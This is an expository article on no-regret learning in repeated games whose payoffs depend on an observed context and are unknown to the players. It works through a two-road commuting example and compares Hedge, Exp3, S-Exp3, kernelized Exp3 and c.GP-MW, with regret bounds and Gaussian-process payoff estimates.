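# No-regret learning in repeated games when payoffs depend on a changing context and are unknown to the players

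## The setting and how a player's performance is measured

A repeated game is a mathematical model of players who repeatedly face the same kind of decision and whose choices affect one another. For example, drivers choose a route each morning, and their travel time depends on the road and on how many other drivers take it. Bidders in a daily auction also play a repeated game. After every round, each player receives a numerical reward. Learning in the game means using past rounds to choose better in later ones.

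No-regret learning is a way of judging and designing such learners. A player's regret, calculated once the rounds are over, is the difference between what it would have earned by following the best simple rule throughout and what it did earn. A method of play is no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero. This standard is deliberately modest. Maddux and Kamgarpour (2023) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* that a player can hardly hope to maximise its total reward without assumptions about how the others learn, whereas vanishing regret is attainable and still meaningful.

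Real decisions add two complications. Circumstances such as the weather change the game from one round to the next, and players can often see them before they act. Players also don't know the formula that determines travel time from roads, traffic and weather. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a conference in 2020, combined the two and gave the resulting class of games its name.

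### One round, step by step

The game has $N$ players, each with $K$ actions. Player $i$'s payoff function $r^i$ gives a reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of the player's own action, the other players' actions and the context. The context is the information about the current round that players see before acting.

1. The players see the context $z_t$.
2. All of them act at the same moment. Player $i$ takes action $a_t^i$; the symbol $a_t^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else.
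3. Player $i$ earns $r^i(a_t^i, a_t^{-i}, z_t)$, but observes it only through noise, as $\tilde r_t = r^i(a_t^i, a_t^{-i}, z_t) + \epsilon_t$.
4. Player $i$ learns $a_t^{-i}$, the actions the others took.

The noise $\epsilon_t$ has mean zero, is independent from round to round, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, so large values are rare.

Every method for these games relies on the payoff function staying fixed while the context and the other players' actions vary. Because it is fixed, a slow trip through snow in January is evidence about trips through snow in February.

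The player knows its own list of actions, the current context and the record of past rounds. It also needs a prior assumption about how smoothly rewards vary, which it expresses through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two combinations of actions and context are. It does not know its payoff function, what the other players want or how they choose, and it cannot foresee future contexts. Sessa and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which both the opponents and whoever or whatever picks the contexts can base their choices on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

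Step 4 is demanding, since no driver learns the route of every other car in the city. In many games, though, a player's payoff depends on the others' actions only through some total, so observing that total is enough. Maddux and Kamgarpour give the examples of traffic, where a driver may observe how full each road was, and of electricity markets, where a participant may observe the aggregate load.

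### Policies and two kinds of regret

A policy is a rule that assigns one action to each context, such as "take the mountain road when it is clear and the valley road when it snows". Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies, $\mathcal{A}$ for the player's set of actions, and drop the index $i$. Let $r_t(a) = r(a, a_t^{-i}, z_t)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given that round's context and what the others did. After $T$ rounds the player's ordinary regret is

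$$R(T) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

the reward of the best single action in hindsight minus the reward obtained. Its contextual regret puts the best policy in place of the best action:

$$R_c(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(z_t)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

Both formulas change only the player's actions and hold the contexts and the other players' actions fixed. Both use the true payoff function, which the player does not know, so the player cannot compute its own regret while it plays. Instead, an analyst proves bounds on the regret or, in a simulation, calculates it from payoffs that the player never sees.

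The number of policies grows very fast: five actions and ten contexts already give $5^{10}$, nearly ten million. Finding the best one in hindsight is easy all the same. A policy can choose in each context without regard to the others, so the maximum splits into one small problem per context:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(z_t)) = \sum_{z} \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} r_t(a).$$

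Always taking the same action is also a policy, so contextual regret is never smaller than ordinary regret. The gap between them depends on how much the best action changes with the context.

### Two roads, two kinds of weather

Suppose a driver chooses each morning between road M and road S, and one other driver does the same. A shorter trip gives a higher reward.

| Weather | Player takes | Opponent on M | Opponent on S |
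|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | M | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Clear | S | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Snow | M | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Snow | S | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In clear weather, road M is faster as long as the other driver stays off it. In snow, road S is better whatever the other driver does. The drivers face this choice on four mornings.

| Round | Weather | Opponent | Reward on M | Reward on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | S | 0.9 | 0.5 |
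| 2 | Snow | M | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Clear | S | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Snow | S | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The best single action is M, which earns 2.3 in total. M earns 1.8 and S earns 1.0 on the two clear mornings, while M earns 0.5 and S earns 1.2 on the two snowy ones. The best policy is therefore to play M when it is clear and S when it snows, which earns 3.0.

A player who took M every morning has ordinary regret $2.3 - 2.3 = 0$ and contextual regret $3.0 - 2.3 = 0.7$. If the same four mornings kept repeating, its ordinary regret would stay at zero while its contextual regret grew by 0.7 every four rounds, an average of 0.175 per round. A player who followed the best policy would have contextual regret of zero and ordinary regret of $-0.7$.

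Contextual regret is still a much weaker standard than perfect play. If we add a fifth morning that is clear, with the opponent choosing M, the best policy still plays M when clear and earns 0.4, for a total of 3.4. A player who guessed the opponent's move correctly all five times would have chosen S that morning, earned 0.6 and finished with 3.6, for a contextual regret of $-0.2$.

The clairvoyant player is too strong a benchmark because no learning procedure can compete with it. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, use the game of matching pennies, in which the player earns 1 for guessing heads or tails correctly and 0 otherwise. Someone who knew each outcome in advance would earn 1 every time, and no procedure can guarantee anything close to that against an arbitrary sequence. The same problem arises when no context occurs twice, because a policy can then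 choose a separate action for every round, and the best policy in hindsight is the clairvoyant player. Fudenberg and Levine, who sorted rounds into categories much as later work sorts them by context, noticed this and required the number of categories to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Learning with many contexts requires some substitute for repetition, usually the assumption that similar contexts call for similar actions.

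A player's performance can be measured against an equilibrium as well as in hindsight. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) adds up, over the rounds, how far the two players' strategies are from a Nash equilibrium of the game for that context, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The two measures can give very different results. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Equilibrium play, which mixes the three moves evenly, earns nothing on average. Always playing paper wins every game in the first half and ties the rest, so a low-regret player also has to exploit the opponent's habit.

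### What the player learns after acting

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, classifies problems of this kind by the feedback the learner gets, how much the environment resists the learner, and the structure of the problem. Contexts are part of the structure, and opponents who may do anything create close to the maximum resistance.

With full-information feedback, the player learns after each round what each of its actions would have earned. On the second morning above, it would learn that M earned 0.2 and that S would have earned 0.7. With bandit feedback, it learns only the reward of the action it took, here 0.2. Feedback in the contextual game lies between the two. The player who took M sees a noisy reward near 0.2 and also sees that the opponent took M. With a good estimate of the payoff function, it could predict what S would have earned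 against an opponent on M in snow.

The benefit of that is clearest from what full information makes possible. The standard method there is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. Let $G_{t-1}(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned in the rounds before $t$. In round $t$ the player takes action $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\, G_{t-1}(a)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\eta\, G_{t-1}(b)\big)},$$

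where the learning rate $\eta > 0$ sets how strongly past success counts. In practice the player keeps one weight per action, multiplies it after each round by $\exp(\eta\, r_t(a))$, where $r_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

With $\eta = 1$ and the weather ignored, the method takes M with probability 0.50 on the first of the four mornings, 0.60 on the second, 0.48 on the third and 0.57 on the fourth. It snows on the fourth morning, yet the player is more likely than not to take M, the road that is worse in snow, because the method's totals combine clear and snowy days. Multiplicative weights in this plain form controls only ordinary regret.

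Randomizing is essential because, as Fudenberg and Levine note, an opponent who predicts the next move can beat any deterministic rule. In matching pennies, that opponent can hold the player to a payoff of zero, while the better of "always heads" and "always tails" wins at least half the rounds, so regret grows by at least a half per round on average.

The regret of multiplicative weights has a short proof. Let $W_t = \sum_a \exp(\eta\, G_t(a))$, so that $W_0 = K$. The final sum is at least as large as its largest term, which gives $\ln W_T \ge \eta \max_a G_T(a)$. In each round, on the other hand, $\ln W_t$ rises by at most $\eta \bar r_t + \eta^2/8$, where $\bar r_t$ is the player's expected reward in that round; this step is Hoeffding's lemma for quantities between 0 and 1. Adding up the rounds and dividing by $\eta$,

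$$\max_a G_T(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar r_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$ makes the two terms on the right equal, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$. The argument does not depend on how the rewards are generated, so it covers opponents who adapt.

With five routes and 100 rounds, the bound is about 9, or 0.09 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is about 90, less than 0.01 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, so having 500 routes instead of five raises it only from 9 to about 18 over 100 rounds. No algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{T \log K}$ in the worst case, a known result restated in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018). A player who does not know $T$ in advance can reach the same order by lowering the learning rate over time.

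The best achievable regret is much larger under bandit feedback. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) gives its order as $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ actions, so it is ten times as large with 500 routes as with five. The common bandit methods estimate the missing rewards by importance weighting, which scales up each observed reward to make up for the rounds in which the player chose another action. The method in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the opponents' actions to estimate the payoff function, fills in the rewards of the actions not chosen, and passes the completed list to multiplicative weights. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log K} + \gamma_T \sqrt{T}$, where the information gain $\gamma_T$ measures how hard the payoff function is to learn. The dependence on $K$ is the same as under full information,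 and the second term comes from having to learn the function.

### Where the ideas came from

Over time, results in this field have largely assumed that the player knows less. The statistician James Hannan proved the founding result in 1957, showing that a player can choose actions so that their long-run average reward is at least as high as that of any fixed action, whatever the other players do. Few people noticed the result, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, suggest may be because his writing and notation were cryptic. They say that computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered it in the 1990s.

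In Hannan's work and David Blackwell's work of the same period, the player knows the whole game and learns the opponent's move after each round. In Subert's *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature* (1967), the player knows only its own list of strategies and is told only its own random loss. It makes test plays less and less often, and otherwise uses the strategy that did best in them. But Subert assumes that the opponent, Nature, fixes its moves before play begins and so cannot react to the player.

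*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) connects regret to the joint behavior of a group of learners. Each player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing a different action every time it played its most recent one, then switches to that action with probability proportional to the gain. If all players do this, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, a broader notion than Nash equilibrium. Each player must know its own payoff matrix and everyone's past actions. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by the same two economists, obtains a similar result for players who know only their own actions and the payoffs they received.

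The 2019 paper by Sessa and colleagues assumes, as Hannan did, that players observe their opponents' moves, but it leaves the payoff function unknown. *Contextual Games* then added the context and the stronger benchmark that goes with it.

### When actions change what comes next

Markov games, the standard model in the theory of multi-agent reinforcement learning, are for situations where players' actions affect which state comes next. The weather is not such a case, because it does not depend on which roads people took the day before. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes play in a Markov game as passing through a sequence of states. In each state, all players act at once and receive rewards that depend on the state and on their joint action. Chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that also depend on the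 joint action.

Players see a state before they act, as they do a context, but their actions can change later states, so the calculation in the road example no longer works. Suppose that every car on S in snow damages the surface, so that S is slow the next day. The player who always took M found S in good repair on the third morning, but under the policy "M when clear, S in snow" it would have found S damaged. The column of rewards for S no longer shows what the policy would have earned, because the policy would have changed the condition of the roads. The opponent might also have chosen different moves on those changed roads, so its recorded moves are unreliable too.

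The comparison therefore has to replay the game. Liu and colleagues divide play into episodes of $H$ steps and write $V^{\mu \times \nu}$ for the player's expected total reward over an episode when it follows policy $\mu$ and the opponent follows policy $\nu$. Over $n$ episodes in which the player used $\mu^1, \dots, \mu^n$ and the opponent $\nu^1, \dots, \nu^n$, the regret is

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( V^{\mu \times \nu^k} - V^{\mu^k \times \nu^k} \right).$$

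The formula holds the opponent's policies fixed, not its actions, and lets the states follow from the alternative policy.

This fairer benchmark is far harder to meet. Liu and colleagues prove that if the player sees only the opponent's actions, regret can be of order $\min(n, 2^H)$ even in a game with a handful of states. With episodes of 30 steps, regret per episode may not start to fall until roughly a billion episodes have passed. This is because an opponent can base its moves on the past in ways the player cannot see, which leaves the player with a decision problem that has a hidden state. Such problems in general take exponentially many trials to learn. If the opponent discloses its policy after every episode, and the benchmark contains only policies that depend on the current state alone, their method's regret grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

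Computation is a second obstacle. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that, if a conjecture from complexity theory holds, players who learn independently in discounted Markov games, where later rewards count for less, cannot in general reach even a weak form of equilibrium to high accuracy in polynomial time. Their algorithm reaches such an equilibrium in slightly more than polynomial time. In contextual games, players using Sessa and colleagues' efficient algorithms approach the corresponding equilibrium without coordinating.

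Contextual games are easier because their benchmark treats the sequence of contexts as fixed. The regret bounds still hold if the contexts depend on past play, but they guarantee less. For example, suppose each day's traffic determines which road the snowplough clears overnight. A driver can have almost no contextual regret and still be stuck with badly ploughed roads, because every policy in the comparison faces the same road conditions that the driver's own choices produced.

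## Whether a simpler method will do

Before estimating a payoff function, a player can try to simplify the problem. It can ignore the context and treat the game as fixed, or it can treat the other players as part of the environment that sets the rewards. Each shortcut works in some games, and simple arithmetic often shows in advance whether it will.

### Ignoring the context

A standard repeated game is a contextual game whose context never changes, as Sessa and colleagues point out. Any method for repeated games will therefore run in a contextual game if the player leaves the context out. Its contextual regret is then its ordinary regret plus the gap between the best policy and the best single action:

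$$R_c(T) = R(T) + \Delta T, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(z_t)) - \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)\Big).$$

Multiplicative weights drives $R(T)/T$ to zero but has no effect on $\Delta$, which is 0.175 in the example with two roads. Suppose each morning's conditions are drawn at random from the four in that example, independently of earlier mornings. A driver who never looks at the weather then earns at most 0.575 a morning on average, whatever the method, while the best policy earns 0.75. The difference adds up to about 64 over a year.

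A context can change the rewards a lot and still leave $\Delta$ at zero. A storm that doubles every travel time doesn't change which road is fastest, so a driver can ignore it. $\Delta$ also depends on the other players. If the other driver switched to road M on clear mornings, road S would be the better choice in all weather, and $\Delta$ would be zero.

### Ignoring the other players

A player who sees the context, acts, and learns only its own reward can treat the game as an adversarial contextual bandit, in which the rewards $r_t(a)$ may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent designs. Guarantees for this bandit problem also hold in the game, because they cover any pattern of rewards that the other players produce. However, this approach does not use the fact that a single fixed payoff function generates all the rewards.

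Simplifying further, by treating each action's reward as random around a fixed average, would be a mistake. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note that the standard upper-confidence-bound method for that case can suffer regret proportional to $T$ on certain fixed sequences. They recommend Exp3 as the safe choice when rewards don't behave like independent draws.

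Exp3 is multiplicative weights with guesses in place of the rewards that the player did not see. Let $\ell_t(a) = 1 - r_t(a)$ be the loss of action $a$. After playing $a_t$, which it chose with probability $p_t(a_t)$, the player sets

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if } a = a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\hat\ell_t(a))$. Dividing by the probability is the importance weighting that bandit methods commonly use, and it makes the estimate right on average.

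The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. Suppose a driver takes road M with probability 0.05, and its loss there would be 0.6. The estimate for M is 0 on mornings when the driver takes another road and 0.6/0.05 = 12 on mornings when it takes M. The average is the correct 0.6, but the standard deviation is about 2.6, more than four times the loss itself.

This noise is where the number of actions enters the regret. In the proof for Hedge, each round adds at most $\eta/8$ to the bound. In Exp3 a round adds $\eta/2$ times the average squared estimate, which is

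$$\mathbb{E}\sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2 = \sum_a p_t(a)\cdot p_t(a)\,\frac{\ell_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)^2} = \sum_a \ell_t(a)^2 \le K.$$

The expected regret is then at most $\ln K/\eta + \eta T K/2$, which the best choice of $\eta$ reduces to $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. With five routes and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 400, against 90 for Hedge. With 500 routes it is about 7,900, against 176 for Hedge. That is 0.79 per round when no reward can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. More refined methods remove the logarithm but not the factor $\sqrt K$.

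To handle contexts, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi run a separate copy of Exp3 for each one and name the result S-Exp3. If context $z$ comes up $T_z$ times, the regrets of the copies add up to

$$\sum_{z} \sqrt{2\,T_z K \ln K} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,T\,|\mathcal{Z}|\,K\ln K},$$

where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of contexts. The inequality holds because the sum is largest when all contexts are equally common. They also give a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|K}$ for cases where the rounds are spread widely over the contexts, so S-Exp3 is close to the best possible for a player who assumes nothing about how contexts or actions resemble each other.

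A player who can write down a short list of $N$ sensible policies can use Exp4, from the same survey, which keeps a weight for each policy and has regret of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ relative to the best policy on the list. If the list contains all $K^{|\mathcal{Z}|}$ policies, $\ln N$ equals $|\mathcal{Z}|\ln K$ and the rate is that of S-Exp3, with far more weights to store. With five actions and ten contexts, a list of only 20 policies reduces $\ln N$ from about 16 to about 3, which cuts the bound by more than half. The guarantee does not bound regret relative to policies left off the list.

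S-Exp3 also shows when it pays to use the context at all. Exp3 without contexts has expected contextual regret of at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K} + \Delta T$. That is smaller than the S-Exp3 bound as long as

$$T < \frac{2K\ln K\,\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal{Z}|}-1\big)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For the two roads and two kinds of weather, the threshold is about 15 mornings. With five actions, 100 contexts and a gap of 0.05, it is over 500,000 rounds, because S-Exp3 must learn from scratch in every context. These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner may reach the threshold much sooner.

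### Adding the others' actions

GP-MW, introduced by Sessa and colleagues in 2019, uses the other players' actions to estimate the payoff function. c.GP-MW is its contextual version.

| What the player learns each round | Method | One context | $\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert$ contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of every action | Hedge | $\sqrt{T\log K}$ | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert\log K}$ |
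| Its own reward | Exp3, S-Exp3 | $\sqrt{TK\log K}$ | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert K\log K}$ |
| Its own reward and the others' actions | GP-MW, c.GP-MW | $\sqrt{T\log K} + \gamma_T\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert\log K} + \gamma_T\sqrt T$ |

Seeing the others' actions improves the guarantee roughly when the information gain $\gamma_T$ is below $\sqrt{|\mathcal{Z}|K\log K}$, where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of contexts and $K$ the number of actions. With ten contexts, that threshold is about 9 for five actions and about 176 for 500. The bounds therefore suggest that a player with few actions has little to gain from estimating the payoff function.

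Measured performance can be better than the bounds suggest. In 2019 Sessa and colleagues generated ten random two-player games with 30 actions per player, in which similar actions had similar payoffs, and ran each for 200 rounds with noisy rewards. GP-MW had much lower regret than Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, against an opponent who moved at random, and it also did better when the two methods played each other. Exp3's own regret bound for 30 actions and 200 rounds is about 202, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing at that length. GP-MW had an advantage in these tests because it was given the kernel that generated the payoffs.

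In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the c.GP-MW paper by Sessa and colleagues, one reviewer called it unrealistic in many settings to assume that players see everyone's actions. Another doubted the gain from replacing $K$ with $\log K$, since $\gamma_T$ might grow with the number of players and outweigh it.

Sessa and colleagues reply to both points that a total, such as the traffic on each road, is often enough. With totals, the payoff function has the same number of inputs whether there are fifty drivers or fifty thousand. The reviewer who raised the point about $\gamma_T$ accepted this only in part, and still held that in the worst case the bound is meaningful only for a small number of players. The totals must also cover the roads the driver did not take, because the method uses them to work out what the driver would have earned there. A driver can get this information from a live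 traffic map, but not from watching the road they are on.

### Learning from one's own reward alone

In some games, the other players' actions can't be summarized by a simple total. For example, a firm might set one of 500 prices in a market where each of twenty rivals' prices matters separately. The firm can't expect to learn a function of 21 prices quickly, but it knows that its profit at 10.00 is a good guide to its profit at 10.05. Exp3 doesn't use this knowledge, because in each round it sets the estimated loss of every price the firm didn't choose to zero.

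*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki, 2026) modifies Exp3 to use the similarity between actions. It represents each action $a$ by a vector $\psi(a)$, chosen so that the kernel value of two actions is the inner product of their vectors.

1. It draws an action, usually by exponential weights and occasionally from a fixed set of especially informative actions. Call the resulting probabilities $p_t$.
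2. It estimates the reward of every action from the single reward it received:
$$\hat r_t(a) = \psi(a)^{\top} G_t^{-1}\psi(a_t)\, r_t(a_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_b p_t(b)\,\psi(b)\psi(b)^{\top} + \frac{\lambda}{T} I.$$
3. It adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for actions about which it has learned little. The term $\lambda/T$ keeps the estimates from exploding but biases them, and the bonus makes up for the bias.
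4. It multiplies each weight by the exponential of $\eta$ times the result.

If the kernel treats all actions as unrelated, the vectors are perpendicular. The estimate is then $r_t(a_t)/(p_t(a_t)+\lambda/T)$ for the action played and zero for the rest, which is importance weighting again. With a smoother kernel, the reward at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices.

In the regret proof, the quantity that is at most $K$ for Exp3 is at most $4\gamma_T^{\text{own}}$ here, where $\gamma_T^{\text{own}}$ is the information gain over the player's own actions. The expected regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T^{\text{own}}\log K}$, even against opponents who react to the player's earlier moves. With finitely many actions, $\gamma_T^{\text{own}}$ is at most about $\tfrac{K}{2}\ln(1+T/K)$, so even with a useless kernel this bound is worse than Exp3's by only a logarithmic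 factor.

Iwazaki also proves that no method can do much better with this feedback. For the two most common families of kernels, squared exponential and Matérn, the lower bounds match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. The proof adds a random disturbance to a fixed reward function in each round, so the player sees the function only through noise. A player who saw the others' actions and had learned how they cause the disturbance could subtract it, so the lower bounds don't apply to c.GP-MW.

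Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*, independently found nearly the same algorithm in the same month and proved the same rate. They assume that the environment fixes all rewards before play starts, which poorly describes opponents who learn, though they consider the extension to adaptive opponents straightforward. Both papers close a gap, since by Iwazaki's account the best earlier method for general reward functions gave no guarantee for Matérn kernels unless the functions were smooth enough relative to the number of dimensions.

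### When this beats watching the others

Neither 2026 paper is about games, so the player has to check that its game fits the method. In round $t$ the environment's reward function is $r(\cdot, a_t^{-i}, z_t)$, the payoff function with everything but the player's own action held fixed. The method needs all of these functions to be smooth under one kernel on the player's own actions. This holds if the payoff function's kernel is the product of a kernel on the player's own actions and a second kernel, with values of at most 1, on the others' actions and the context. Fixing the other inputs then never makes the function less smooth than the payoff function. The requirement also holds for the Matérn kernel, which isn't a product, because it depends only on the distance between two points.

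With several contexts, the player can run one copy of kernelized Exp3 for each, as in S-Exp3. Adding up the copies' regrets gives a bound of order

$$\sum_z \sqrt{T_z\,\gamma_{T_z}^{\text{own}}\log K} \;\le\; \sqrt{T\,|\mathcal{Z}|\,\gamma_T^{\text{own}}\log K}.$$

The derivation assumes that the sequence of contexts doesn't depend on the player's moves. Each copy also needs a rough estimate of how often its context will come up to set its learning rate.

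c.GP-MW has to learn the payoff function over every combination of own action, others' actions and context. Call the information gain over that larger space $\gamma_T^{\text{joint}}$; it is at least as large as $\gamma_T^{\text{own}}$. With a single context, and leaving constants aside, a little algebra shows that kernelized Exp3 then has the smaller bound for any number of actions up to nearly nine million. So in a game without contexts, watching the others does not improve the published guarantee.

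Contexts change this, because c.GP-MW learns one payoff function for all of them, while each copy of kernelized Exp3 learns alone. c.GP-MW has the smaller bound once

$$|\mathcal{Z}| > \frac{\big(\gamma_T^{\text{joint}}\big)^2}{\big(\sqrt{\gamma_T^{\text{own}}}-1\big)^2 \log K}.$$

If, for example, $\gamma_T^{\text{own}}$ is 10, $\gamma_T^{\text{joint}}$ is 50 and there are 500 actions, the break-even point is about 86 contexts. For a single learner facing a fixed function, Zhang and colleagues list several methods that improve the older rate $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. The same improvement to c.GP-MW would lower this break-even point to about two contexts.

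Kernelized Exp3 has a larger advantage when payoff functions are rougher. The Matérn family has a parameter $\nu$ that is larger for smoother functions, and $\gamma_T$ grows roughly like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for a function of $d$ numbers. If $\nu = 2.5$ and the player's action is a single number, such as a price, the regret bound for kernelized Exp3 is of order $T^{0.58}$ per context, however many rivals there are. The bound for c.GP-MW includes a term for learning the payoff function, which is of order $T^{0.79}$ if one further number affects the reward, $T^{0.88}$ for two and $T^{0.94}$ for three. With four, this term is of order $T$, so the bound no longer guarantees that average regret falls to zero.

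The comparison needs qualifying because both 2026 papers assume that the player observes its reward exactly, whereas in a contextual game the observation is noisy. Zhang and colleagues note that noise can raise the lowest achievable regret in some problems with linear rewards. For a finite action set and bounded noise, the proof still seems to work. Zero-mean noise leaves the estimates unbiased and increases their squared size by a constant factor, and a lower learning rate limits the effect of the largest estimates. But neither paper works this out. Iwazaki also bounds only the expected regret, relative to an action that does not depend on the random outcomes, while the bounds for GP-MW and c.GP-MW hold with high probability for the regret that the player actually incurs.

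Computation is the remaining difficulty. Kernelized Exp3 inverts a $K \times K$ matrix in every round, which is easy for 500 prices but impractical for a fine grid in several dimensions. Iwazaki gives a faster approximate version with the same regret rate.

### Which method to try first

- **The best action hardly changes with the context, or the game is short.** Leave the context out. The formula for the break-even number of rounds gives a rough idea of what "short" means.
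- **There are few actions and few contexts.** Use S-Exp3, which needs no kernel and no view of the other players. If the player trusts a short list of policies, Exp4 is better still.
- **There are many similar actions and few contexts, and the other players are numerous or hidden.** Run one copy of kernelized Exp3 per context, with some caution if the rewards are noisy.
- **There are many contexts, and the others affect the reward through a few totals that the player can see.** Estimate the payoff function and use c.GP-MW.
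- **Contexts rarely repeat and the other players are hidden.** None of these methods has a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Neu, Olkhovskaya and Vakili that shares information between similar contexts, but it assumes that contexts arrive at random, and its regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt K$.

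## Estimating the payoff function from past play

c.GP-MW depends on a good estimate of the payoff function, and estimating it is hopeless without some assumption about the function's shape. Suppose the player has five actions, sees ten possible contexts and faces twenty rivals with five actions each. Its payoff function then has about $5 \times 10^{15}$ separate values. If they could be anything at all, a reward at one combination would reveal nothing about any other. Watching the rivals would not help, and the player might as well use Exp3.

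The player can estimate payoffs from past play because similar combinations of actions and context are assumed to earn similar rewards. The kernel defines "similar", and a bound on the payoff function's norm limits how much rewards can differ between similar combinations.

### What a kernel assumes

Let $x = (a, a^{-i}, z)$ be a combination of the player's action, the others' actions and the context, described by $d$ numbers in all. The kernel assigns a value $k(x,x')$ to each pair of combinations. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, whose length scale $\ell$ sets the distance over which rewards stay related.

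Each kernel comes with a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The members are weighted sums of kernel "bumps" centred at various points, $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j k(x, x_j)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm of such a sum is

$$\lVert f\rVert_k = \Big(\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Sessa and colleagues assume that the payoff function belongs to this family and that its norm is at most some number $B$. What that means for rewards follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $k(x,x)=1$ for every $x$, then

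$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \lVert f\rVert_k\,\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}.$$

With the squared exponential kernel and $\ell = 1$, rewards at two points 0.1 apart can differ by at most about $0.1B$, and at two points 1 apart by at most $0.89B$. A reward that drops from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.1 therefore needs a norm of at least 10. So the assumption allows sharp changes, but only if the player sets $B$ high and accepts more uncertainty about the rest of the reward function.

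### The estimate and its uncertainty

After $t$ rounds the player has seen combinations $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and noisy rewards $\mathbf{y}_t = (\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_t)$. Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(\tilde r_s - f(x_s)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_k^2,$$

so it trades closeness to the data against smoothness, with the regularisation parameter $\lambda > 0$ setting the balance. The minimum has an explicit formula, and a companion formula gives the uncertainty:

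$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ gives each past reward a weight that depends on $x$. It solves the linear equations $(\mathbf{K}_t+\lambda \mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{k}_t(x)$, where $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the $t$ past combinations, and $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the table of similarities among the past combinations. The same two formulas give the mean and variance of a Gaussian process, a random function, after noisy observations, which explains the "GP" in GP-MW. The Gaussian process is used only for calculation, and the payoff function isn't random.

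The value of $\sigma_t$ depends only on where the player has data, not on the rewards, so the player can work out in advance how much it would learn from a given observation.

The upper confidence bound adds a multiple $\beta_t$ of the uncertainty to the estimate and cuts the result off at 1, the largest possible reward:

$$\mathrm{ucb}_t(x) = \min\{\mu_t(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x),\ 1\}.$$

After each round, the player computes this bound for each of its own actions, holding the other players' actions and the context as they were in that round, and passes the values to the multiplicative weights algorithm.

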